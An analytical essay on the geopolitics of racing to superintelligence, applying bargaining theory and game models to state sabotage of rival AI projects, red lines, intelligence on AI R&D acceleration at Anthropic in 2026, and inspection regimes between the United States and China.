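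AI projects could stop being vulnerable to attack without any government deciding to protect them. *Against racing to AGI* raises the possibility that AI-driven monitoring will make covert sabotage less and less feasible, and companies already have commercial reasons to keep out hackers and thieves. As companies improved their security, states would lose the mildest attacks first and be left with the ones most likely to start a war.

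## Why a rational state might strike first

Two states that go to war destroy part of what they are fighting over, so both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that the war would produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995), who also thinks that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, asked why sensible leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. His theory helps explain when a state might attack a rival's AI projects without anyone being reckless or mistaken.

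### Why bargains fail

Suppose two equally strong states want a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.15. Each has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth

0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35

to each. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.35 is better for both than war. States do make such deals under threat. Talk of force in the US Senate, for example, apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana to the United States.

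Private information can prevent a deal, because each government knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and has reasons to exaggerate or hide them. If both states in the example think they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.55 from a war, and no division of the prize can satisfy both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, perhaps partly because Japan had concealed what it could do. Japan could have revealed its strength, but that would also have helped Russia prepare.

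Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks AI will make this problem worse. Satellites can reveal a rival's data centres, but not which algorithms are running inside them or how capable the models are.

Dominance through superintelligence may be a prize that two states cannot divide, but they could still draw lots for it, or one could buy the other off with something else. However, the loser of the draw might then decide to fight anyway. Powell (2006) concluded that indivisibility is a form of commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them might not keep it.

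### A state that expects to grow weaker

Commitment problems are most serious when power is about to shift. Suppose one of the two states will soon have superintelligence, which will cut the other's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1. The declining state can still get 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 by fighting now. After the shift, the stronger state can expect 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 from a war, so it will never concede more than 0.25. The declining state therefore attacks now, because waiting would leave it with at most 0.25.

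Fighting now is worth only 0.35 to the rising state as well, so it would rather avoid this war by promising its rival 0.4 permanently and keeping 0.6. But both governments can foresee that once the rising state has superintelligence, it could get 0.75 by fighting and would no longer have a reason to keep the promise.

In general, if the rising state later concedes as much as it rationally could, the declining state has reason to fight only when its chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined war costs. Here it falls by 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.3. If a war cost each side 0.25, the declining state would do better to accept its decline. If a nuclear war cost each side more than half the value of the prize, no shift in power would be large enough to justify one, because a chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1. Sabotage short of open war has much lower costs,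 so a nuclear power could still find it worthwhile.

All this assumes that the attack comes in time and works. A strike on data centres may fail to stop the project, and the attacker would then be at war with a state that has superintelligence, which is worth 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. If the strike has only an even chance of working, its value is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.15,

which is less than 0.25, so the state waits. It would attack only if the strike were more than 75% likely to work.

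However, 0.25 is the most that the stronger state would concede. It could offer nothing, and the declining state would still prefer that to a war worth −0.05. If the declining state expects to be offered nothing, it has much less to lose by attacking. The strike with a 50% chance of success, worth 0.15, is now better than waiting, and the state would attack at any success rate above 12.5%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how the declining state expects a dominant rival to behave. The rival can make promises about this but can hardly prove that it will keep them.

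It also depends on how likely superintelligence is to bring dominance. Delaney thinks a country that developed it alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter on his essay puts the chance below 10%, because undermining a nuclear second strike is so difficult. Suppose the strike in the example is certain to work, the rival would make the largest concessions it rationally could, and the two states would remain equally powerful if superintelligence proved less decisive. The declining state would then attack only if it thought its power was more than 75% likely to collapse. The figure would be different if the rival were less generous or the strike less reliable, but two governments with the same intelligence and weapons could still reach opposite decisions because one agreed with Delaney and the other with the commenter.

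### Making a promise that lasts

Delaney argues that letting a rival have superintelligence would be quite attractive compared with risking a nuclear war, if the rival could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. Governments usually have some reason to keep treaties, because other countries may cut trade or military cooperation with a state that breaks them. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore such penalties.

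He suggests two ways to provide a guarantee. Lie detection much better than today's could show whether leaders sincerely intend to keep a treaty, and developers could build the superintelligence to refuse to help its own country disempower others. Lie detection is the weaker idea because a leader may be sincere before the shift in power and change his mind after it, or lose office to somebody who never made the promise. An AI built to refuse would provide a longer-lasting guarantee, but a rival would need some way to confirm that the AI's owners could not retrain it.

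Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power suddenly enough to create a serious commitment problem. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He also objects to assuming that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If it could, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, immediately. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

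The delays matter because a slow shift gives the two sides more time to bargain. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.1 a year for four years. No single year's loss is larger than the cost of a war, so a government that looks only one year ahead never attacks. A government that looks further ahead may still attack to avoid the total loss, but it has several years to catch up, and its rival has several years to compensate it. A rapid intelligence recursion would remove most of that time.

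### Choosing whether to race

In several formal models, two states, usually the United States and China, choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. Some of these models include no attack, but they help explain how a state might come to consider one.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two identical countries choose simultaneously between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating while the other country is careful therefore brings an expected gain of

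*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

and costs *c*. When *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. When *c* is larger, mutual caution becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither country would gain by changing its choice alone.

The following payoffs use the invented values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, which give *g* = 16.

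| A country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, when catastrophe costs 10 | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate, when catastrophe costs 10 | 66 | 50 |
| Careful, when catastrophe costs 30 | 60 | 14 |
| Accelerate, when catastrophe costs 30 | 46 | 30 |

When *c* is 10, a country always does better by accelerating. When *c* is 30, it does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious, and by accelerating if its rival accelerates. It should therefore be cautious only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is higher than *g*/*c*, here 16/30, or about 53%. As the shared danger grows, a country needs less trust in its rival to choose caution, but it always needs some.

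Making the prize less one-sided has a similar effect. If the loser received 70 instead of 20, *g* would fall to 6, and even a catastrophe cost of 10 would make mutual caution stable.

The model's weakest assumption is that both governments have the same estimates of the benefits and dangers. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real governments' estimates may differ. If Washington thinks *c* is 30 and Beijing thinks it is 10, Beijing accelerates regardless. Washington then accelerates too if it knows what Beijing thinks, even though it fears a catastrophe more than Beijing does.

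### The case for restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two premises of the people who want America to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. It argues that the same premises make a race disastrous.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a US superintelligence project might attack before the project was finished, gambling that a limited strike would not lead to all-out war. The United States could avoid this danger only if its nuclear-armed rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not tell how close it was, or expected to win the race themselves. Tighter security would make it harder for rivals to keep up by spying, but it would also give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game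 in which states behind in the race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

A project that survived a rival's attack would have to advance extremely fast to outrun every other country, so its developers would have little time to learn how to control the AI. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even the winner of a race would probably gain little.

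In their game, two states each choose to cooperate or race. If both cooperate, each receives 10. If both race, each receives 1. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. If *r* is the chance that the rival cooperates, cooperating is better when 10*r* > 2*r* + (1 − *r*), which is true when *r* is above 1/9, or about 11%. They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

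This argument depends mostly on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and if it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that an American project could be kept under control, and that China would not dare to attack it, would choose a much higher number. An attack also appears in the game only as one reason for the low payoff from racing, not as a move a player can choose, so the game can't be used to predict whether a state that believed its rival was cheating would join the race or bomb the data centres.

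Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would go ahead with building superintelligence. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a catastrophe. A government concerned only with national survival would choose the 10% risk. Restraint becomes rational when the government has good reason to put the chance of China building one below 10%.

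Martin and Kelly (2026) also conclude, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That cannot be true in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, because each country would then do better by racing, whatever the other did. The conclusion therefore depends on showing either that a country that raced alone would end up worse off than if it had cooperated, as Katzke and Futerman believe, or that the two countries will deal with each other for long enough that a country would lose more than it gained by cheating.

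### A race already under way

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier result. His two states are already close to AGI, and each is deciding whether to deploy it before the other does. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it stays under control, and *D* the damage that each state suffers if it does not. In the simplest version the loser gets nothing. The two states' expected payoffs are

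first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected damage is the same for both, so deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is.

Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike is (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, where *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the enemy. Unlike the threshold for deploying AGI, it rises with *D*. With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.9, the nuclear threshold is about 12 and the AGI threshold is about 1.1. If *D* rises to 1,000, the nuclear threshold rises to about 112 and the AGI threshold remains at 1.1.

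Suppose AGI is worth 5 and *D* is 100. The state that deploys first can expect 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the state that waits can expect −10. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each rushes to be first. Tan calls the range of AGI values where this happens the suicide region, which runs from 1.1 to 12 in this example. Someone who cared equally about both states would count the damage twice and deploy only if AGI were worth more than about 23.

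In the model, the chance of keeping control rises with time according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research makes progress. If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance is only 39% after one year and takes about 4.6 years to reach 90%. States that have just started therefore need more time the most, but the fear of losing makes them the least likely to get it.

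A state has even more reason to deploy first if it thinks it is more likely than its rival to control AGI. If it puts its own chance at 90% and its rival's at 89%, the threshold for deploying falls from 1.1 to zero when the damage, *D*, is 100. That one-point gap is enough because the state believes that going first protects the world. With a larger gap, it would deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it. The damage does matter in this version, but a larger *D* makes the state deploy sooner.

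The same cancellation occurs in the payoff table for Abraham and colleagues' model. In the column where the rival accelerates, both payoffs include the loss from a catastrophe, so that loss does not affect the choice. The models' results differ because Abraham and colleagues allow for a rival that might be careful, while Tan assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the state waits.

That certainty is the weakest part of Tan's model. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability *q*, and that otherwise nothing happens. The threshold for deploying first becomes

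*V* = (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π.

This reduces to Tan's result when *q* is 1 and to the nuclear formula when *q* is 0. When *q* is a half, the threshold is about 6.7 and again rises with *D*, because the damage is irrelevant only if waiting does nothing to prevent it.

### Adding sabotage to the race

A state that can sabotage its rival can reduce *q*. Suppose sabotage stops the rival with probability 0.8 and lowers the saboteur's payoff by 2, and that nobody deploys AGI if it succeeds. With *D* at 100, the expected payoff from sabotage is 0.2 × (−10) − 2 = −4, compared with −10 for waiting and −6.5 for deploying AGI worth 5. Sabotage is the best of the three, and it remains better than deploying first unless AGI is worth more than about 7.8. If *D* is 1,000, that threshold rises to about 88, so a larger catastrophe does discourage states from deploying once sabotage is possible.

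But a higher *D* also makes states more willing to attack. Suppose sabotage is so provocative that it lowers the state's payoff by 20, perhaps because it could start a war. When *D* is 100, the payoff from sabotage is −22, and the state does better to race or wait. When *D* is 1,000, the payoff from sabotage is −40, compared with −100 for waiting and −96.5 for deploying first. Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise governments' estimates of *D*. If they were able to sabotage each other, the same disaster might lead one of them to do so.

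This limits how far Tan's model applies to MAIM, though it does not refute his conclusion about a race in which nobody can be stopped. Threats of sabotage are supposed to work by changing what happens to a state that tries to go first, and the states in his model cannot make such threats.

In Root's game, the United States and China can sabotage each other. The first version is a prisoner's dilemma played once. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium both choose sabotage. An example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if both sabotage, each gets 4. If only one sabotages, it gets 12 and the other gets 2. Each country therefore does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does.

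This is more pessimistic than the strike-or-wait example in the previous section, where a state attacked an exposed rival only if it was sufficiently afraid of being attacked. Here a country gains by sabotaging even a rival that it trusts completely. That assumption is the most open to doubt, because a country that cared only about its own growth would often benefit from a prosperous trading partner. The country must therefore also value being ahead, or expect to take something from the rival once the rival has fallen behind.

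The result also requires sabotage that usually works. Suppose a failed attempt provokes retaliation and leaves the saboteur with 2. Sabotaging a cooperative rival with a success rate of *s* is then worth 12*s* + 2(1 − *s*), which exceeds the 10 from cooperation only if *s* is above 80%. That success rate might be achievable against a single training run. Mazarr doubts that either country could sabotage the other's whole AI industry that reliably without nuclear weapons, and if he is right, mutual sabotage is no longer inevitable.

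Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will restrain states and that they will seldom have to carry it out. In the equilibrium of Root's one-off game, however, both countries commit sabotage, and both are poorer as a result. The tabletop exercises that MIRI described, with sabotage on both sides, were closer to Root's game.

### How much time is left

Countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time can punish cheating later, which may make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. This does not work if they know when the game will end, because each will cheat in the final round, when there is no later punishment to fear. Neither then has a reason to behave well in the round before, and so on back to the beginning. Cooperation is easier to sustain when the countries do not know which round will be the last.

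Abraham and colleagues therefore also model a race in which AGI might arrive in any round. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI carefully, and that if either accelerates, both will do so from then on. As in the earlier case, a catastrophe means a loss of 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In every round without AGI, each country earns 5 if both are careful and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 7. With these invented returns, both countries keep to the agreement as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round is below about 60%. Above that, the chance of winning immediately is worth more than the future benefits of cooperation.

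This assumes that each country sees at once what the other has done. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon study a version in which states can also cheat secretly. Fear of a catastrophe deters some of the cheating, because the cheater would suffer too, but it does not deter a state that is mainly trying to reach AGI first. Such a state is deterred only if it expects to be caught and punished. As AGI comes to seem imminent, the threat of punishment also weakens, because less time is left to carry it out. The only penalties that still matter would apply after AGI exists, and they are hard to impose on a state that has just become dominant.

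Root finds that repeated play, the possibility of "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make competition worse. The finding about repeated play is compatible with the other results, because repetition allows countries to cooperate but does not oblige them to. Two countries that begin by sabotaging each other can go on doing so indefinitely, though the shared dangers in his final version of the game might eventually give them a reason to stop.

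The danger of an attack is likely to rise as the race nears its end. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early stages, when each state can see that its rival is years from AGI. Near the end, the state that is behind could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose. Tan thinks it might then rush out an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. But a state that is badly behind may have no system to deploy. Like the declining state in Fearon's theory, it would have little time left to bargain and no reason to believe its rival's promises, and sabotage might be its only remaining option.

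## Red lines and knowing how far a rival has got

A state that would attack only when its rival was close to superintelligence has to decide what counts as close and find out how far the rival has got. A government that wants to deter an act usually draws a red line, a stated or understood threshold that triggers the threatened response when crossed. If the United States wants to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, for example, the line is the start of the invasion. China could not invade without crossing it, satellites would detect the fleet, and both governments know where the line is.

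David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, sets three conditions for a red line. A rival must be unable to do what the other side fears without crossing the line, the other side must be able to detect the crossing, and the line must be clear enough to communicate. He also sets conditions for the threat behind the line, such as that the state making it has the means and the will to carry it out.

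### Where the line could go

Data centres and their power supplies are the easiest things to see, because they are large enough to show up on satellite pictures. A limit in megawatts or chips is also simple to state. Abecassis would like states to draw their red lines this early, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and he accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. Governments are already too late to draw some of these lines. The 751-megawatt Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, for example, would breach a limit of 500 megawatts.

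A rival might also develop superintelligence without a very large site. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies spent on their frontier models and used much less equipment, partly because it had better algorithms. A country that could repeat this on the way to superintelligence might never cross a red line set in megawatts.

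A limit on the number of calculations used in a training run would leave data centres free to serve ordinary customers. It is just as easy to state but much harder to check from outside, because satellite pictures do not show what the chips are doing. Abecassis points out that developers can also improve a model considerably after the main training run, by training it further or connecting it to software that helps it plan and use tools. A model that stayed under the limit could therefore become dangerous later.

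A state could instead draw the line at dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Such a line comes closer to what governments fear, but even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to program better is probably making it better at AI research too. The line could therefore cover ordinary commercial work.

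Supporters of MAIM usually propose an intelligence recursion as the red line. Hendrycks expects a recursion to last for months and to be visible to rivals. If it is the only fast route to superintelligence, it also meets the condition that a rival cannot bypass the line. But Abecassis thinks a state that waited for a recursion would be reacting at the last possible moment. He worries about breakout, a rapid move from acceptable uses of AI to a decisive advantage. AI that writes ordinary software may be a short step from AI that designs a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Thousands of AIs writing software would also look much the same from outside as thousands doing research.

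Hendrycks and Khoja answer that if waiting for a recursion proves too late, better transparency would let states agree on earlier triggers. For now, a state can choose an early red line and see when a rival crosses it, but the rival might avoid that line or cross it innocently. A late line is harder to avoid, but it is also harder to see when a rival has crossed it.

### Watching a rival from outside

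Arnold finds four problems with observing a rival's AI. One is that chips, computing power and data centres, which spies can count, may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them.

A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it before its rival understood what had happened. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, which makes observation harder. Arnold thinks observation is easier for China than for the United States because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although the leading ones increasingly publish their models, which foreigners can then study.

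The last problem is espionage itself. An agent who copies a laboratory's files may be checking its progress or stealing its methods, and the victim cannot easily tell which. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to pretend to be behind, which makes real signs of weakness less believable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race causes these problems, and that frightened governments would be guessing at a rival's progress even without MAIM. They are right about the cause, but MAIM ties attacks to that progress, so it can work only as well as governments can measure it.

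### A recursion that arrives by degrees

Abecassis also warns of salami slicing, in which a rival advances in steps so small that none seems to justify a response. Ten increases of 7% each roughly double the pace of research, but it would be hard to order an attack over any one of them. He expected AI's contribution to AI research to grow gradually like this, and as of November 2026 there was good evidence that it had.

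Researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and they attributed most of it to AI's help with research. A foreign intelligence service that tracked only the size of training runs would have missed the speed-up.

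A full recursion had not begun, because human researchers were still in charge and, as METR understood it, AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's staff saw signs that this might soon change.

The change inside the company was probably much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capability depends on both methods and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding new methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the discovery of methods speeds up only with the square root of the labour, so the required increase in labour is between

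2² = 4 and 3² = 9

times. Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold on average, although that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. If these estimates are roughly right, a rival who watched only the results would have seen a much smaller change than the one in the laboratory.

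Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is reached when AI accelerates the company's progress so much that it achieves in one year what would previously have taken two. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

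On 10 November Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as its policy allows, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerned only that model. In another amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

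A red line based on expected progress gives earlier warning than one based on observed progress. But a rival who used it would rely on forecasts, and Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

### What a foreign intelligence service could have concluded

An analyst in Beijing could have learned what Anthropic was trying to do without using spies. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to its competitors without it. The analyst could also have learned from METR's report that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason.

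Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Publishing the evidence would have helped a rival judge how worried to be, but it could also have helped the rival catch up.

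Anthropic's released models were a poor guide to its progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration came from unreleased models, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos.

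The analyst would also have found that specialists disagreed about what came next. Cotra thought that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation led to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI was much less capable at messy, real research than benchmarks suggested. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability had grown far more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. Better tests may not resolve the disagreement soon, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues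 (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

A careful intelligence service could have reported in November that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic and that people still directed the work, but it could not have said with any confidence whether full recursion was six months or several years away. Most of its evidence would have arrived about a year after the acceleration began, and only because Anthropic had invited an outside evaluator.

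A spy who had seen the redacted evidence would have done better, but perhaps not much better. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. American analysts studying a Chinese laboratory that had not invited an evaluator like METR would have had less evidence.

### Two ways to be wrong

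A state watching a rival can mistake an ordinary project for a breakout, or miss a real breakout. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is hoarding advanced chips and concluding that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. The officials might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until it is too late.

False alarms can easily outnumber correct ones if breakouts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of large AI projects are breakouts, and that some warning sign appears in 90% of breakouts and 10% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are breakouts, and 45 of those show the sign. Another 950 are ordinary, and 95 of those show it too. The chance that a project with the sign is a breakout is

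45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. A state that attacked whenever it saw the sign would hit an ordinary project about two times out of three, and would still miss five breakouts.

More sensitive detection would hardly help. If the sign appeared in 99% of breakouts, only 34% of alarms would be correct. If the detection rate stayed the same but the sign appeared in 1% of ordinary projects instead of 10%, 83% of alarms would be correct. An intelligence service therefore gains most by learning to rule out innocent explanations. It also has to avoid checking too often. If each monthly check had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, an ordinary project would have a 72% chance of setting off at least one in a year.

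A rational government might still attack on such weak evidence. Suppose that an attack always stops a breakout, and that missing a breakout is *k* times as bad as attacking an ordinary project. Attacking then has the lower expected cost if the chance of a breakout is above

1 / (1 + *k*).

When that chance is 32%, the government attacks if it thinks missing a breakout is more than about twice as bad as making a mistaken attack. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would probably put this ratio, *k*, far higher. The rival could work this out and might strike first to protect an innocent project, much as Schelling's householder and burglar might each shoot in self-defence.

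### Leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States warns that a severe cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. It does not specify how severe, yet no rival has tested the warning by taking down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that depend on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as the threshold, however, because they think the term means too little to guide anyone. They suggest starting with a fairly vague line and clarifying it through regular talks. If talks failed, early and mild attacks would show the rival that it had gone too far.

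The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because when a government's hackers black out a city, both the government and the victim know what has happened. The only doubt is whether the damage is bad enough to provoke a nuclear response. But a laboratory moving gradually towards a recursion may not know how close it is, as Anthropic's statements illustrate. And while courts can decide what "reasonable" means in a disputed case, none could settle a disagreement between Washington and Beijing about whether research had become too autonomous.

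Mild early attacks are a better answer to salami slicing. If a rival advances in small steps, a state can respond in small steps too, without having to prove that any single advance crossed a line. But if an attack hits an ordinary project by mistake, the rival will misjudge where the line is. The attacker must also be able to measure the steps, and METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 even with access to Anthropic's data.

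### Threats and inspection rights

Inspections could make both the red line and the warnings more reliable. But Abecassis objects that the plan to obtain inspections through threats is circular. A threat to respond when a rival crosses a red line is credible only if the state can detect the crossing, and it may need inspections to do that.

He considers forcing a rival to be more open by threatening things a state can already see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. He calls this a seemingly unprecedented form of blackmail and expects states to resist it. Anything a government disclosed under threat would also need careful checking, since it would have strong reasons to hide what matters most.

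A state could also treat the refusal of inspections as the red line. It would know when its inspectors had been turned away, even if it could not see inside the laboratory, so a breach would be easy to detect and to explain. But many innocent projects would also refuse inspections. Anthropic would not let a friendly American nonprofit publish details that might help competitors, so China would learn very little about Anthropic's intentions if the company refused to admit Chinese inspectors.

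### What inspectors could check

Inspections have been hard to negotiate even when both sides wanted an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It asked for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

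For AI, large data centres and their power supplies are a reasonable place to start. Once an agreement covered them, it could require their operators to hand over records of how they had used their chips. Daley describes a further step, in which chips would use cryptography to prove how they had been used without revealing the details of the training.

He works through an agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A jointly run office would compare reports of chip use with inventories of chips and ask for access to a site when the two did not match. Other countries would have to take part, because a developer might otherwise train its model on chips abroad.

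An agreement of this kind would give warning of a new model before its training finished. It would be less useful for detecting a recursion in progress, since much of the work would be done by existing models acting as researchers. Inspectors would also need records of how those models were used, and would have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming.

Inspections would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit the 140 projects that showed the warning sign in the earlier example. They correctly identify 90% of the breakouts and mistake 10% of the ordinary projects for breakouts, and their mistakes are unrelated to the ones that produced the warning. They would flag about 40 breakouts and about 10 ordinary projects, so roughly 80% of the projects they flagged would be breakouts, compared with 32% for the warning sign alone. However, about ten breakouts would go undetected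 instead of five.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider early work on AI-assisted inspections promising. An AI inspector that reported only a verdict would give away few secrets. Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after the dangerous stage of the race. Both governments would also have to trust the software. The host might worry that it was passing on more than a verdict, and the inspecting government might worry that the host had tampered with it.

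Daley draws three warnings from arms control. Access that reassures a rival also exposes secrets and weaknesses. Better AI analysis can catch more cheating, but it can also extract more secrets from the same records. And if a government limits access to protect those secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the remaining doubt to demand more intrusive checks. The first danger is particularly serious under MAIM, because a state could use a list of its rival's most important chips and what they do to choose targets.

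He assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress and that neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to be permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring. Inspections should therefore be easiest to agree on early in the race, when neither side is close to winning.

They would also help a state show that it was holding back. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its successors more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check the delay, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. A suspicious government would have no more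 reason than a critic to rely on these promises.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but mainly about accidents and military use. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he left chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the September meeting as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails.

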